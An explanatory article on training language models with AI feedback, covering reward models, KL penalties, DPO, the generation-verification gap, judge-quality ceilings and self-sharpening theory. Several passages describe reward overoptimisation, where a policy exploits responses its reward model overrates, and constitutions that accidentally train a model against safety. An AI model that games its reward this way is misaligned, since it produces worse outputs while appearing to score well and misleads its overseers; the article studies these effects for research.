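# Training language models on AI feedback: does it scale with model size, and what limits a model that judges itself?

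## How training on AI feedback works, and what could scale or reach a limit

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model using judgments of quality made by a language model rather than a person. It is based on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), one of the main techniques behind assistants such as ChatGPT. In RLHF, annotators compare pairs of responses, typically tens of thousands of pairs, and an algorithm makes the model more likely to produce the sort of response they preferred. RLAIF works the same way, except that a language model compares the responses.

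Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, first tried training on AI feedback at the AI company Anthropic. One attraction is its lower cost. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, estimate that labels from a model cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes the method as replacing the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$, given a prompt $x$, with the probability that a model does. The questions to answer are how well the model's preferences approximate a person's and how the model's errors affect training.

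The policy is the language model being trained. The judge is the language model whose verdicts or scores supply the training signal. Papers also call the judge a labeler, feedback model or verifier.

### One prompt through the pipeline

In one of Bai and colleagues' example prompts, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. Given this prompt, the policy writes two responses, which differ because each word is sampled from the probabilities the model assigns to every possible next word. Suppose response A recommends an app for the job, and response B declines and explains why.

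A program now puts the conversation, both responses and a written principle into a prompt for the judge. One of the principles asks for the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The judge need not write a verdict, because the program reads the probabilities it assigns to "(A)" and "(B)" as the next piece of text and rescales them to add up to one, say 0.2 and 0.8. This pair is a soft label, which records how strong the preference was as well as which response won. Lee and colleagues run every comparison twice with the order swapped and average the results, because models tend to favour the response in a particular position, whatever it says.

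Many such labels (Bai and colleagues generated 182,831) go into training a reward model, a network that gives a single response a numerical score $r(x,y)$. Training adjusts the scores until their difference reproduces the judge's preference:

$$P(B \succ A) = \sigma\big(r(x,B) - r(x,A)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

For a preference of 0.8, the two scores must differ by ln 4, about 1.39. Their absolute values don't affect the preference.

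Then comes the reinforcement learning. The policy answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the algorithm shifts the policy's weights towards higher scores. Left to itself this goes wrong, since the reward model is reliable only on text resembling its training pairs, and the policy can wander off into text that it overrates. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, describe the end state as incoherent gibberish. Designers therefore subtract a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's output distribution $\pi$ away from its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Kullback-Leibler divergence measures the distance, and a number β sets the price:

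$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The problem has an exact solution, which Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, use for the case of a model that rewards itself:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

In the wifi example, training to this optimum multiplies the odds of B against A by exp(1.39/β). If the two responses started out equally likely, β = 1 gives odds of 4 to 1, which match the judge's own preference. With β = 0.5 the odds are 16 to 1, and with β = 0.1 they are about a million to one. A weak penalty therefore turns a mild preference in the judge into a near-certainty in the policy, whether or not the judge is right.

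### Variants of the pipeline

Constitutional AI adds a supervised phase before this process. A model trained only for helpfulness answers harmful prompts, then criticises and rewrites each answer four times, using a principle as a guide. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewrites, then used it to write the response pairs and as the starting policy. For each comparison, they drew one of 16 principles at random. The AI labels covered only harmlessness, and the same reward model was also trained on 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. When the judge reasoned step by step before answering, its probabilities moved close to 0 or 1, and the policy learned to give more extreme responses. Clamping the labels to between 40 and 60 percent helped, as one would roughly expect from the arithmetic on β.

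Training can also skip the reward model. The reward model's training pairs come from the starting policy, so they resemble the policy's output less and less as the policy changes, a problem Lee and colleagues call staleness. In their direct version, the judge rates each new response from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. The program averages the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each, and rescales the result to lie between −1 and 1. This requires running the judge throughout training. In the standard pipeline, the judge runs only while the labels are made, so using a very large one is practical.

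Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) drops the reinforcement learning instead, along with the separate reward model. Young (2026), in *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?*, restates the derivation. Turn the solution above around, and the reward comes out in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term depends on the prompt alone and cancels when one subtracts the reward of one response from that of another. So the policy can go straight into the reward model's loss. With $y_w$ for the response the judge preferred and $y_l$ for the other, training minimises

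$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

In theory, this has the same optimum as the longer route of training a reward model and then applying reinforcement learning. In practice, the longer route can still do better. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy et al., 2026) finds most support for the explanation that, when checking an answer is simpler than producing one, a reward model is easy to learn, and reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward model.

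The crudest variant is rejection sampling, which samples many responses, keeps the best, and fine-tunes the model on those as if people had written them. Patel (2025) explains the method step by step in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*.

### Which model judges which

For interpreting a result, the identity of the judge matters more than the choice among these variants.

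When the judge is stronger than the policy, the policy may improve only by picking up abilities the judge already has. Lee and colleagues note that training a reward model on AI labels is a form of distillation, which means training one model to imitate another. In their main experiments, Google's PaLM 2 Large judges a policy built on the much smaller PaLM 2 Extra-Small.

A judge the same size as the policy can still differ from it in training. In the same-size experiment, the judge was an Extra-Small model tuned to follow instructions, and the policy was an Extra-Small model tuned to summarise Reddit posts. The paper reserves the term "strict self-improvement" for a run on helpful dialogue in which the judge and the starting policy were the same checkpoint, meaning the same saved weights. It reports gains in both setups and with a larger judge.

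Constitutional AI is only loosely an example of a model judging itself. Bai and colleagues describe it as self-improvement, but their judge was typically a plain pretrained model, and their policy was a related but separate checkpoint that had been fine-tuned.

The policy and the judge are strictly the same checkpoint only at the start, because training changes the policy. Researchers can freeze the judge at the starting checkpoint, as Lee and colleagues did and as Huang and colleagues assume in their theory. The training target then stays fixed, and the formula for π* describes the policy that training moves toward. Researchers can also let the judge change with the policy, so that in every round (one cycle of generating, judging and training) the current model judges its own output. Unlike a frozen judge, this one could improve along with the policy. It could also get worse, because training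 that makes a flaw more common in the model's answers may also raise the score that the same weights give to that flaw.

### Three quantities that "scaling" can refer to

Judge agreement is the share of response pairs on which the judge picks the response that humans preferred or that an answer key marks as correct. Much of the evidence concerns it, probably because measuring it takes no training run. For example, Bai and colleagues' finding that larger models identify harms better is about judge agreement.

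The gain per round is how much one cycle of training raises true quality. When there is no answer key, researchers often report a win rate, the percentage of cases in which human raters prefer the trained policy's response to the untrained policy's. The end point is the quality reached when further rounds of training produce no measurable change.

An invented example shows how loosely the three are connected. Suppose a model has the same probability *p* of correctly answering each of 100 questions. In every round it writes two answers per question, the judge picks one, and training makes the new answers follow the distribution of the picks exactly. The judge is frozen. On a share *a* of the questions it always prefers a right answer to a wrong one, and on the rest it always prefers the wrong one. Its pick affects accuracy only when one answer is right and the other is wrong, which happens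 with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The first round therefore changes the average probability of a correct answer by *p*(1 − *p*)(2*a* − 1).

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers at the start | 50% | 80% |
| Judge agreement | 70% | 81% |
| Gain in the first round | 10 points | 10 points |
| End point | 70% | 81% |

The large model's judge agreement is 11 points higher than the small model's, but both models gain the same amount in the first round because the large model gives its judge fewer mixed pairs to decide (32 percent of pairs against 50). With enough rounds, each model ends up giving whatever answer its judge prefers, so it is right only on the questions where the judge is right. The small model climbs steadily from 50 to 70 percent. The large model rises to 90 percent and then falls to 81, because it starts out mostly right on the questions its judge gets wrong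 and ends up always wrong on them. Real judges are less consistent than this, and a KL penalty would prevent some of the decline. Still, someone who stopped after one round would report the same gain for both models.

Lee and colleagues found a milder mismatch in practice. They trained two reward models for summarisation, and the one that agreed more often with held-out human preferences (77.9 percent against 74.2 percent) produced the worse policy.

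### The generation-verification gap

A fourth measure, also a number one can obtain without training anything, sits between judge agreement and the gain per round. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define it for a generator *f* and a judge *g*. Let *J*(*f*) be the average true quality of *f*'s answers. Let the judge score those answers, and let the scores decide how much weight each answer gets. The generation-verification gap is the resulting change in average quality:

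$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f \text{ reweighted by } g\text{'s scores}\big) - J(f).$$

If a model answers one question ten times and gets four answers right, its average quality *J*(*f*) is 0.4. The judge scores all ten answers, and a filter keeps the top five. If three of those five are right, their average quality is 0.6 and the gap is 0.2. If two are right, the gap is zero, the same as keeping five at random would give on average. If only one is right, the gap is −0.2, and training on the kept answers would make the model worse. A perfect judge would keep all four right answers and one wrong one, giving an average quality of 0.8 and the largest possible gap, 0.4.

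For a single question, a line of algebra turns the definition into

$$\mathrm{gap} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,u)}{\mathbb{E}[w]},$$

where *w* is the weight an answer receives (here 1 or 0) and *u* its true quality. In the example the covariance is 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1, and dividing by 0.5 gives back 0.2. The formula makes it plain that a good judge is not enough. A model that gives the same answer ten times has a gap of zero under any judge whatever, since there is nothing to select.

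A model that is already right 99 percent of the time cannot have a gap above 0.01, so Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the gap by the room left for improvement. In the ten-answer case, the relative gap is 0.2/0.6, or one third. Filtering is also relevant to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which reweights answers in the same way but uses exp(score/β) as the weight instead of a cut-off.

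A round of training can improve a model by less than the gap if the model imitates the selected answers imperfectly. It can also improve the model by more than the gap, for uninteresting reasons. Some of Song and colleagues' models scored higher after fine-tuning partly because they had learned the answer format the benchmark required, which is a good reason to measure the gap directly rather than infer it from scores before and after.

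The definition allows *f* and *g* to be the same model, but a positive gap then looks odd. Under the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing data cannot increase the information they carry about anything else. A model's judgments of its own answers come from the same weights as the answers. The written principles come from outside the model, but Bai and colleagues note that these principles contain few bits of information, and asking the model to choose the better answer does not reveal which answer is better. Young asks why a model that already had information about what is harmful would write harmful text, and how the judgments of a model without that information could be useful.

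Huang and colleagues reply that self-training extracts knowledge that is already in the model but hard to reach, and creates no new knowledge. The ten answers fit this description, since all four right ones existed before the judge saw them and selection only made them more common. Still, something in the model must distinguish those four from the other six, and ordinary generation must not have been using it. Song and colleagues conclude that improvement cannot continue indefinitely, because no new information comes in. The remaining questions are what the model uses to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and how much of it a model has.

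## Theory: how judgment quality limits one round of training

Young answers both questions with the latent value hypothesis, which holds that pretraining on internet text leaves a model with human values encoded in its internal representations. According to the hypothesis, the model makes little use of these values in ordinary generation but draws on them when given a constitution (the written principles in the judge's prompt). Young turns the idea into a small mathematical model and derives a supposed ceiling on RLAIF from it. The derivation is sound for the case it covers, a choice between two responses, but the result may not be a ceiling.

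### Knowing and doing as separate directions

When a language model reads a prompt *x* and a response *y*, it computes a long list of numbers, the representation $h(x,y)$, on which its later computations draw. Young assumes that the true quality *S* of the response is a weighted sum of those numbers plus noise:

$$S(x,y) = \langle h(x,y), v^* \rangle + \varepsilon.$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The list of weights $v^*$ is the direction in the space of representations along which quality rises. The noise ε covers whatever affects quality but isn't captured in the representation. It is normally distributed with mean zero and is independent of *h*. In the paper, quality mostly means harmlessness, but the algebra doesn't depend on that.

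The log-probability of a response is $\langle h, w\rangle$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, so the generation direction *w* points towards responses the model is likely to produce. Judging uses a different direction, $v_c$. With constitution *c* in the prompt, the judge gives a response the score $\langle h, v_c\rangle$, and the logistic function turns the difference between two scores into a preference, as it does for a reward model. Training on these preferences under a KL penalty multiplies each response's probability by $\exp(\lambda\langle h, v_c\rangle)$, where λ corresponds to 1/β. This adds $\lambda\langle h, v_c\rangle$ to the log-probability, so the only effect of training is to replace *w* with $w + \lambda v_c$.

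We can illustrate this with invented numbers for the wifi prompt. Suppose *h* has two entries, one for harmlessness and one for how directly the text answers the question. Response A, which recommends an app, is (−1, 1), and response B, which declines, is (1, 0). Only harmlessness counts towards quality, so $v^*$ = (1, 0). Text that follows a question usually answers it, so pretraining might produce *w* = (0.2, 1). This gives A a score of 0.8 and B a score of 0.2, which makes A more likely than B by 1.8 to 1. A principle about ethical behaviour might give $v_c$ = (0.7, 0). The judge then scores A at −0.7 and B at 0.7, and prefers B with a probability of 0.8. Training with λ = 1 adds these scores to the original ones, for totals of 0.1 and 0.9, which makes B more likely than A by 2.2 to 1.

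Before training, the first entry of *h* already held the information that hacking a neighbour's wifi is harmful, but *w* gave it a weight of only 0.2. In Young's explanation of how a model can learn from itself, "knowing and doing are decoupled", and training makes the information the judge uses available to the generator.

Young argues that $v_c$ will typically line up with $v^*$ better than *w* does. This could be true because pretraining shapes *w* to predict text, including harmful text. In support, Young cites interpretability research that found one dominant direction governing whether a model refuses a request, and weaker directions for features such as role-play. These findings make the linear assumption plausible, at least for refusals. But a refusal direction could exist without any constitution activating it, and Young assumes that the text of a prompt selects a direction without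 explaining how.

### When a round of training helps

For small λ, the change in average quality is

$$\Delta \approx \lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(S, \langle h, v_c\rangle\big),$$

with the covariance taken over the untrained policy's responses. If one rescales the entries of *h* so that they have equal spread and no correlation with each other, this becomes $\lambda\langle v_c, v^*\rangle$. So a little training helps whenever the judge's score correlates positively with true quality. Young shows that the condition survives if quality is a smooth curved function of *h* instead of a linear one.

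*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves an exact version that holds for a KL penalty of any strength β and needs no assumption about representations. The covariance formula for the generation-verification gap gives the gain at the optimum when the weight is exp(score/β).

Young's abstract states a stricter condition, that the constitution's direction must correlate with true values better than the default direction *w* does. The algebra doesn't require this. Suppose all three directions have length one, and the overlap with $v^*$ is 0.6 for *w* and 0.3 for $v_c$. Training still raises average quality by 0.3λ, even though the constitution correlates less with true values than *w* does. Replacing *w* with $w + \lambda w$ would raise quality by 0.6λ. This replacement makes the model more strongly favour outputs that are already likely,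 as lowering the sampling temperature does. The constitution must therefore meet the abstract's condition to improve quality more than making the model more confident in its defaults would, a process related to the sharpening discussed in the next section.

The covariance can also be negative. Young proves that some constitutions in the theoretical model are harmful. They activate antisocial directions that pretraining has also encoded, so training makes the policy worse. Someone would need access to the training pipeline to use one deliberately, and Young thinks accidents are more realistic. A well-meant principle about authenticity, "not being preachy" or respect for the user's autonomy might activate a direction that runs against safety, and nobody could tell from reading it. Using a more capable model doesn't prevent this, because the better a model encodes a value, the more efficiently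 a harmful constitution can train against it. Young therefore recommends testing constitutions by their effect on behaviour, and perhaps combining several.

Most constitutions cover more than one value, which makes a good direction harder to find. Young shows that, in a plane containing one direction for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, the directions that improve both fill an angle of 180° minus the angle between the two values. A third of all directions improve both if the values are 60° apart, and a sixth do if they are 120° apart. If the values point in opposite directions, any constitution that improves one makes the other worse.

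### What an imperfect judge costs

Even with the best constitution, the judge can only use information that the representation *h* contains. Encoding quality, ρ, measures this limit as the correlation between true quality *S* and $\langle h, v^*\rangle$, the best score that any linear judge could compute from *h*. If true quality has standard deviation σ across the policy's responses, the best score has standard deviation ρσ, and ρ² is the fraction of the variance in quality that the representation captures. With ρ = 0.5, it captures only a quarter of the variance.

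The ceiling theorem compares this judge with a perfect one. Young's proof covers only the simplest kind of selection, in which the policy writes two responses and the judge picks one.

A perfect judge always picks the better of two responses, and that response's quality exceeds the pair's mean by half the difference between them. If the two qualities are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average difference is 2σ/√π, so a perfect judge gains an average of σ/√π, or about 0.56σ, over picking at random.

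The real judge picks the response with the higher score. By the same calculation the winner's score is on average ρσ/√π above the mean. The noise adds nothing to this and takes nothing away: it is independent of *h*, so among the judge's picks it still averages zero. The gain in true quality is therefore ρσ/√π, and the loss against the perfect judge is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} - \frac{\rho\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} = \frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}.$$

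This is the smallest possible loss for a judge that reads *h*, because any other constitution lowers the judge's correlation with true quality and so increases the loss. The loss is 0.28σ for ρ = 0.5, exactly half of the possible gain, and 0.056σ for ρ = 0.9.

Judge agreement is easier to measure than ρ and can be calculated from it. If the judge's scores and true quality are jointly normal, the judge picks the truly better of two responses with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, which is 67 percent for ρ = 0.5 and 86 percent for ρ = 0.9.

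With an imperfect constitution, the effective correlation is ρ times the cosine of the angle between $v_c$ and $v^*$. For example, a model with ρ = 0.9 whose constitution points 60° away from the right direction has an effective correlation of 0.45, so its judgments are worse than those of a model with ρ = 0.5 and an ideal constitution. Young therefore treats promptability, the range of preferences that some prompt could produce, as a bottleneck separate from ρ. This makes judges of different sizes harder to compare, because a low score might mean that the model lacks the knowledge or only that the prompt failed to elicit it.

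### Whether larger models have a higher ρ

A corollary extends the theorem to scaling by stating that if ρ rises with model capacity, the loss falls as models grow. The mathematics doesn't establish that ρ rises, because it includes neither model size nor training data. Young expects ρ to rise because larger models have more capacity and see more pretraining text. That's plausible, but the paper contains no new experiments and no measurement of ρ in any model. Young cites Lee and colleagues' comparison of labelers of different sizes as consistent with the corollary, but it is also consistent with several other explanations.

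ρ may rise with model size faster for some values than for others, so there may be no single curve relating the two. Young conjectures that distinctions common in pretraining text, such as toxic versus non-toxic, produce strong directions in the model's representation, while finer ethical distinctions are rare in the text and produce weak ones. If so, feedback from a model would work well for the common distinctions and badly for culture-specific norms, novel dilemmas and values that changed after the training data ended. Young expects human feedback to remain necessary in those cases.

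When a model judges itself, even a large increase in ρ doesn't guarantee a larger gain. The gain is proportional to ρσ, and σ may shrink as the policy improves because its responses may be more uniformly good, as with the mixed pairs in the earlier example of a small and a large model. A large judge training a small policy avoids this problem because σ depends on the policy, not the judge.

### More selection raises the gain

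The proof covers a choice between two responses. Young writes that the bound extends to general policies "by standard arguments" but doesn't give those arguments. The word "ceiling" starts to be misleading at this step.

Let the policy write *n* responses instead of two and let the judge pick the one with the highest score. Write $m_n$ for the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. The steps of Young's proof go through as before: the winner's score is $\rho\sigma m_n$ above average, and the noise still averages zero. The gain is therefore $\rho\sigma m_n$, in units of σ:

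| Responses to choose from | Perfect judge | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.05 | 0.58 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.59 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.92 | 1.62 |

With 16 responses, the judge with ρ = 0.5 gains about 0.88σ, while a perfect judge choosing between two gains 0.56σ. The imperfect judge needs only five responses to gain more than that. So the bound fails for general policies if the comparison is with a perfect judge choosing between two responses. If the comparison is with a perfect judge choosing among the same *n* responses, the loss is $(1-\rho)\sigma m_n$, which grows with *n*. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) proves this formula for a similar Gaussian model, in which the error is in the judge's score instead of in true quality. The formula is the same in both models because it depends on the error only through the correlation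 ρ.

Best-of-*n* selection is a fair stand-in for training here. Monteiro Paes and colleagues computed the highest reward attainable at each KL divergence for a safety task and a summarisation task, and found that best-of-*n* came close to it. Two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, fell well short of it, so real training may stop improving for reasons unrelated to the judge.

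If *h* has a normal distribution, training that moves *w* to $w + \lambda v_c$ raises average quality by exactly $\lambda\langle v_c, v^*\rangle$ for every λ, so the gain has no upper limit in Young's own model. The distance from the starting policy also grows with λ. At a KL divergence of *K* from that policy (in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms), the gain is $\rho\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ with the best constitution and $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ with a perfect judge.

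So ρ determines what share of the attainable gain a judge secures at a given selection pressure, but not how large that gain is. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) calculates the KL divergence for best-of-*n* as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 0.19 nats for choosing between two responses and 1.84 for choosing among 16. A weak judge can make up for its weakness by choosing among more responses, as long as nothing else goes wrong, but the number required rises steeply. To match a perfect judge that chooses among 16, a judge with ρ = 0.5 would need $m_n$ = 3.53, which takes several thousand responses.

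### What would make a hard limit

The obvious candidate is a limit on selection, such as a KL penalty or a fixed number of samples. Such a limit is often useful because a policy that moves far from its starting point may lose abilities the reward doesn't measure. Quality may also have a maximum, which a normal distribution doesn't allow for. For example, an answer to an arithmetic problem can't be better than correct.

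A limited supply of preference labels has a similar effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, assume that the qualities of different responses are independent normal draws, so that a comparison carries information only about the two responses in it. For *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K*, they prove that the gain cannot exceed

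$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where *p* is the fraction of all responses that are candidates for a given prompt. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different responses, about 2*pM* of them candidates for the prompt. However far training moves the policy, it cannot do better than the best of those.

Their experiment treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as true quality. They trained much smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on between 600 and 300,000 of the large model's preferences, then measured the true quality of the responses the smaller models selected. The best attainable gain closely followed the square root of log *M* in every setting, though a plain logarithm often fitted about as well.

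Young claims that the bottleneck is ρ, not the amount of preference data, so a larger judge with fewer labels may beat a smaller one with more. In Young's model, every comparison helps estimate the same direction $v_c$, and further labels are worthless once training has found it. Aouad and colleagues assume almost the opposite, and in their experiment more data kept helping, though slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises their theoretical limit by only 37 percent (with *p* = 1), while going from ρ = 0.5 to ρ = 0.9 raises the gain in Young's model by 80 percent. Favoring the larger judge looks right on these figures, at least for someone who already has a fair number of labels, but Young's claim that the amount of data isn't the bottleneck is too strong. The experiment can't settle how much the judge's size matters, because the same 70-billion-parameter model supplied all the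 labels and defined what counted as true.

Aouad and colleagues also ran a version in which random errors reversed 33.6 percent of the labels, and the gain still grew in roughly the same way. More comparisons average out random errors, but they can't supply information that was never in the representation. Agreement with the truth alone doesn't show which of these problems a judge has. A judge with random errors at this rate agrees with the truth on 66 percent of pairs, and a judge with ρ = 0.5, whose representation lacks information, agrees on 67 percent.

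### Errors that selection can find

In the analysis so far, optimizing a policy harder against the judge's score improves it, though less efficiently than with a perfect judge. This follows from the assumption that ε is independent of *h*. Training reweights responses according to *h*, so under this assumption it cannot favor responses whose true quality falls short of their score. The assumption therefore rules out exploitation, which a later section covers.

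Gao and colleagues make the same point about a judge whose score is true quality plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed, true quality must always rise with the score, on average by a fixed fraction of the score's increase. That fraction is true quality's share of the score's variance. In their experiments, true quality rose and then fell, so they conclude that either the noise had a different distribution or there was another kind of error. Yu and colleagues saw the same rise and fall with best-of-*n*. They had a small Llama model answer school maths problems and an open reward model choose among its answers. Accuracy peaked at 79.3 percent but fell to 71.5 percent when the reward model chose among 512 answers. On a set of harder and more varied problems, it fell from 17.3 percent to 1.7 percent. No value of ρ between 0 and 1 produces such a drop in the Gaussian model. Yu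 and colleagues attribute it to unusual responses that the reward model overrates, which appear more often in larger samples.

The result of training also depends on how often extreme errors occur. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study a reward made up of true quality plus an error. If the two are independent, both are light-tailed (extreme values are rare, as in a normal distribution) and quality has no upper bound, then weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can get an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting model, yet be no better than that model. This is possible because a response with an enormous undeserved score needs only a tiny increase in probability to raise the average. Rewards from the two open reward models they examined looked mostly light-tailed, which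 supports Young's choice of a normal distribution. But Kwa et al. also think that real errors are not independent of quality, and Young's result depends on independence more than on any other assumption.

Young's model can represent systematic error as the part of $v_c$ that points away from $v^*$. If the constitution favours detailed answers as well as harmless ones, training makes answers more detailed. Because quality is linear and detail has no weight in $v^*$, this never lowers quality in the model, however detailed the answers become. Real answers can have too much detail, and Young concedes that the framework breaks down for values such as detail, assertiveness and formality, where the best amount is somewhere in the middle.

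The same Gaussian arithmetic shows how it breaks. Let detail be a quantity with spread 1 that averages 0 before training, and let quality be minus the squared distance from an ideal level of 1. Training along the direction of more detail moves the average to λ, so that average quality is

$$-(\lambda - 1)^2 - 1.$$

It starts at −2, rises to −1 at λ = 1, and returns to −2 at λ = 2. Beyond that, the policy is worse than it was before training, even though the judge's score rises throughout.

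## Theory: what a model converges to when its reward is its own judgment

In Young's framework the judge has a direction of its own, $v_c$, which the constitution selects. Huang and colleagues analyse self-training without one. Their self-reward is the log-probability that the starting model assigns to a response:

$$r_{\text{self}}(x,y) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

This loop contains about as little outside information as possible, because the model is given no prompt for a verdict and no written principles. Sharpening here means any training that shifts a model towards responses with a higher self-reward. The definition also covers prompted judges, but the theorems use the log-probability as the self-reward.

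With this reward, the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty becomes

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}.$$

Training raises each response's probability to a power greater than one, then rescales the results to add up to one. When β = 1, the power is two. As β shrinks towards zero, all the probability moves to the most likely response. In Young's notation, this is training along *w* itself.

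### Why a model needs training to give its own favourite response

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, but this does not always produce the most likely response. Suppose the first token is X with probability 0.6 or Y with probability 0.4. Two endings each have a probability of 0.5 after X, while one ending has a probability of 0.9 after Y. The most likely response then starts with Y and has a probability of 0.36, compared with 0.30 for each response that starts with X. Greedy decoding picks X first, so it cannot produce the most likely response.

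Huang and colleagues show that finding a model's most likely response is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every model. Computing the probability of a given response is easy. In their account, the hard-to-reach knowledge that self-training extracts is the result of searching for the most likely response, which ordinary generation does not do.

Training can do the search once and store the result in the weights, which computer scientists call amortisation. In the simplest method, rejection sampling, the model learns to imitate whichever of *N* sampled responses has the highest log-probability. Greedy decoding is guaranteed to find the stored response once its probability exceeds one half, because each of its tokens is then more likely than all the alternatives combined. In the example, β = 1/3 is just enough, because raising the probabilities to the fourth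 power and renormalising increases 0.36 to 0.51.

### One prompt, three answers

Whether any of this helps depends on which response is the favourite. Take an invented prompt with three possible answers, to which the model gives probabilities of 40, 35 and 25 percent:

| | Power | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 40.0% | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| β = 1 | 2 | 46.4% | 35.5% | 18.1% |
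| β = 1/3 | 4 | 57.5% | 33.7% | 8.8% |
| β = 1/7 | 8 | 73.2% | 25.1% | 1.7% |
| β → 0 | ∞ | 100% | 0% | 0% |

If A is right, sharpening raises accuracy on this prompt from 40 percent towards 100. If B is right, accuracy rises by half a point, then falls to zero. B gains at first because C loses probability to both of the other answers. This fits the covariance condition, since B's log-probability is slightly above the average for the three answers. A test at only β = 1 would show an improvement in both cases.

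Over many prompts, a fully sharpened model's accuracy equals the share of prompts on which the original model's most likely response is right. How often the original model answered correctly matters only through its effect on which response ranks first.

A response here means the complete text, so the most probable response can be wrong even when the most probable answer is right. For example, the right answer might have a total probability of 60 percent, spread over three derivations of 20 percent each, while the wrong answer has 40 percent in a single wording. Majority voting avoids this by adding up the probabilities of all responses with the same final answer. When Huang and colleagues selected among responses, majority voting and dividing the log-probability by the response's length both generally gave larger gains than the plain log-probability.

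### Coverage

A search by sampling can only find what the model sometimes writes. If the favourite response has a probability of 1 percent, 50 samples include it 39 percent of the time, and 300 samples 95 percent of the time. Huang and colleagues measure this difficulty with the coverage coefficient, the average over prompts of one divided by the favourite's probability:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right], \qquad y^*(x) = \arg\max_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

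A low coefficient means good coverage. Because the coefficient averages inverse probabilities, a few hard prompts can dominate it. If the model gives its favourite response a probability of 50 percent on nine prompts and 0.01 percent on a tenth, the coefficient is about 1,000.

For some classes of models, every algorithm that learns only by sampling from the starting model and reading its probabilities provably needs at least on the order of $C_{\text{cov}}\log|\Pi|/\epsilon^2$ samples (up to a logarithmic factor), where ε is the share of prompts on which the trained model may fail and log|Π| measures how many different models the training could produce. Fine-tuning on the best of *N* samples achieves this rate when *N* is roughly $C_{\text{cov}}/\epsilon$, so no algorithm of this kind can do much better in the worst case.

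A reinforcement learning algorithm with a bonus for exploring unfamiliar responses can avoid this dependence on coverage. It samples from the changing policy instead of the starting one, so the number of samples it needs can depend on the structure of the model class instead. For models whose log-probabilities are linear in a fixed list of *d* features, the form Young assumes, that number grows with *d* even where the coverage coefficient is exponential in *d*. The result requires a clear gap in probability between the most likely response and the second most likely. It is also quite stylised, as the paper concedes, since anyone who knew the parameters of such a model could sharpen it by multiplying them by a constant.

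The coverage condition requires the model to already give its favourite answer enough probability. People often describe this as a requirement about good answers, which is accurate only if the favourite is good. In the three-answer example, the coefficient is 1/0.4 = 2.5 whichever answer is right, so coverage measures how easily training can reach the favourite, not whether the favourite is good.

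### Are likelier responses more often right?

Huang and colleagues checked this on school and competition mathematics, logic puzzles and university science questions, with seven models. In every combination of model and task, correct responses tended to have higher log-probabilities than incorrect ones. Picking the most likely of up to 50 responses always beat drawing one at random. It also beat greedy decoding for at least one model on every task, and on at least one task for every model, but not in every combination. Most of the gain came from the first 10 or 20 samples.

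More samples sometimes lowered accuracy. Llama-3.2-3B was so weak on some tasks that its probabilities were a poor guide to which responses were correct. GPT-3.5 lost accuracy on school mathematics because short responses have higher probabilities and leave out the reasoning that leads to a right answer.

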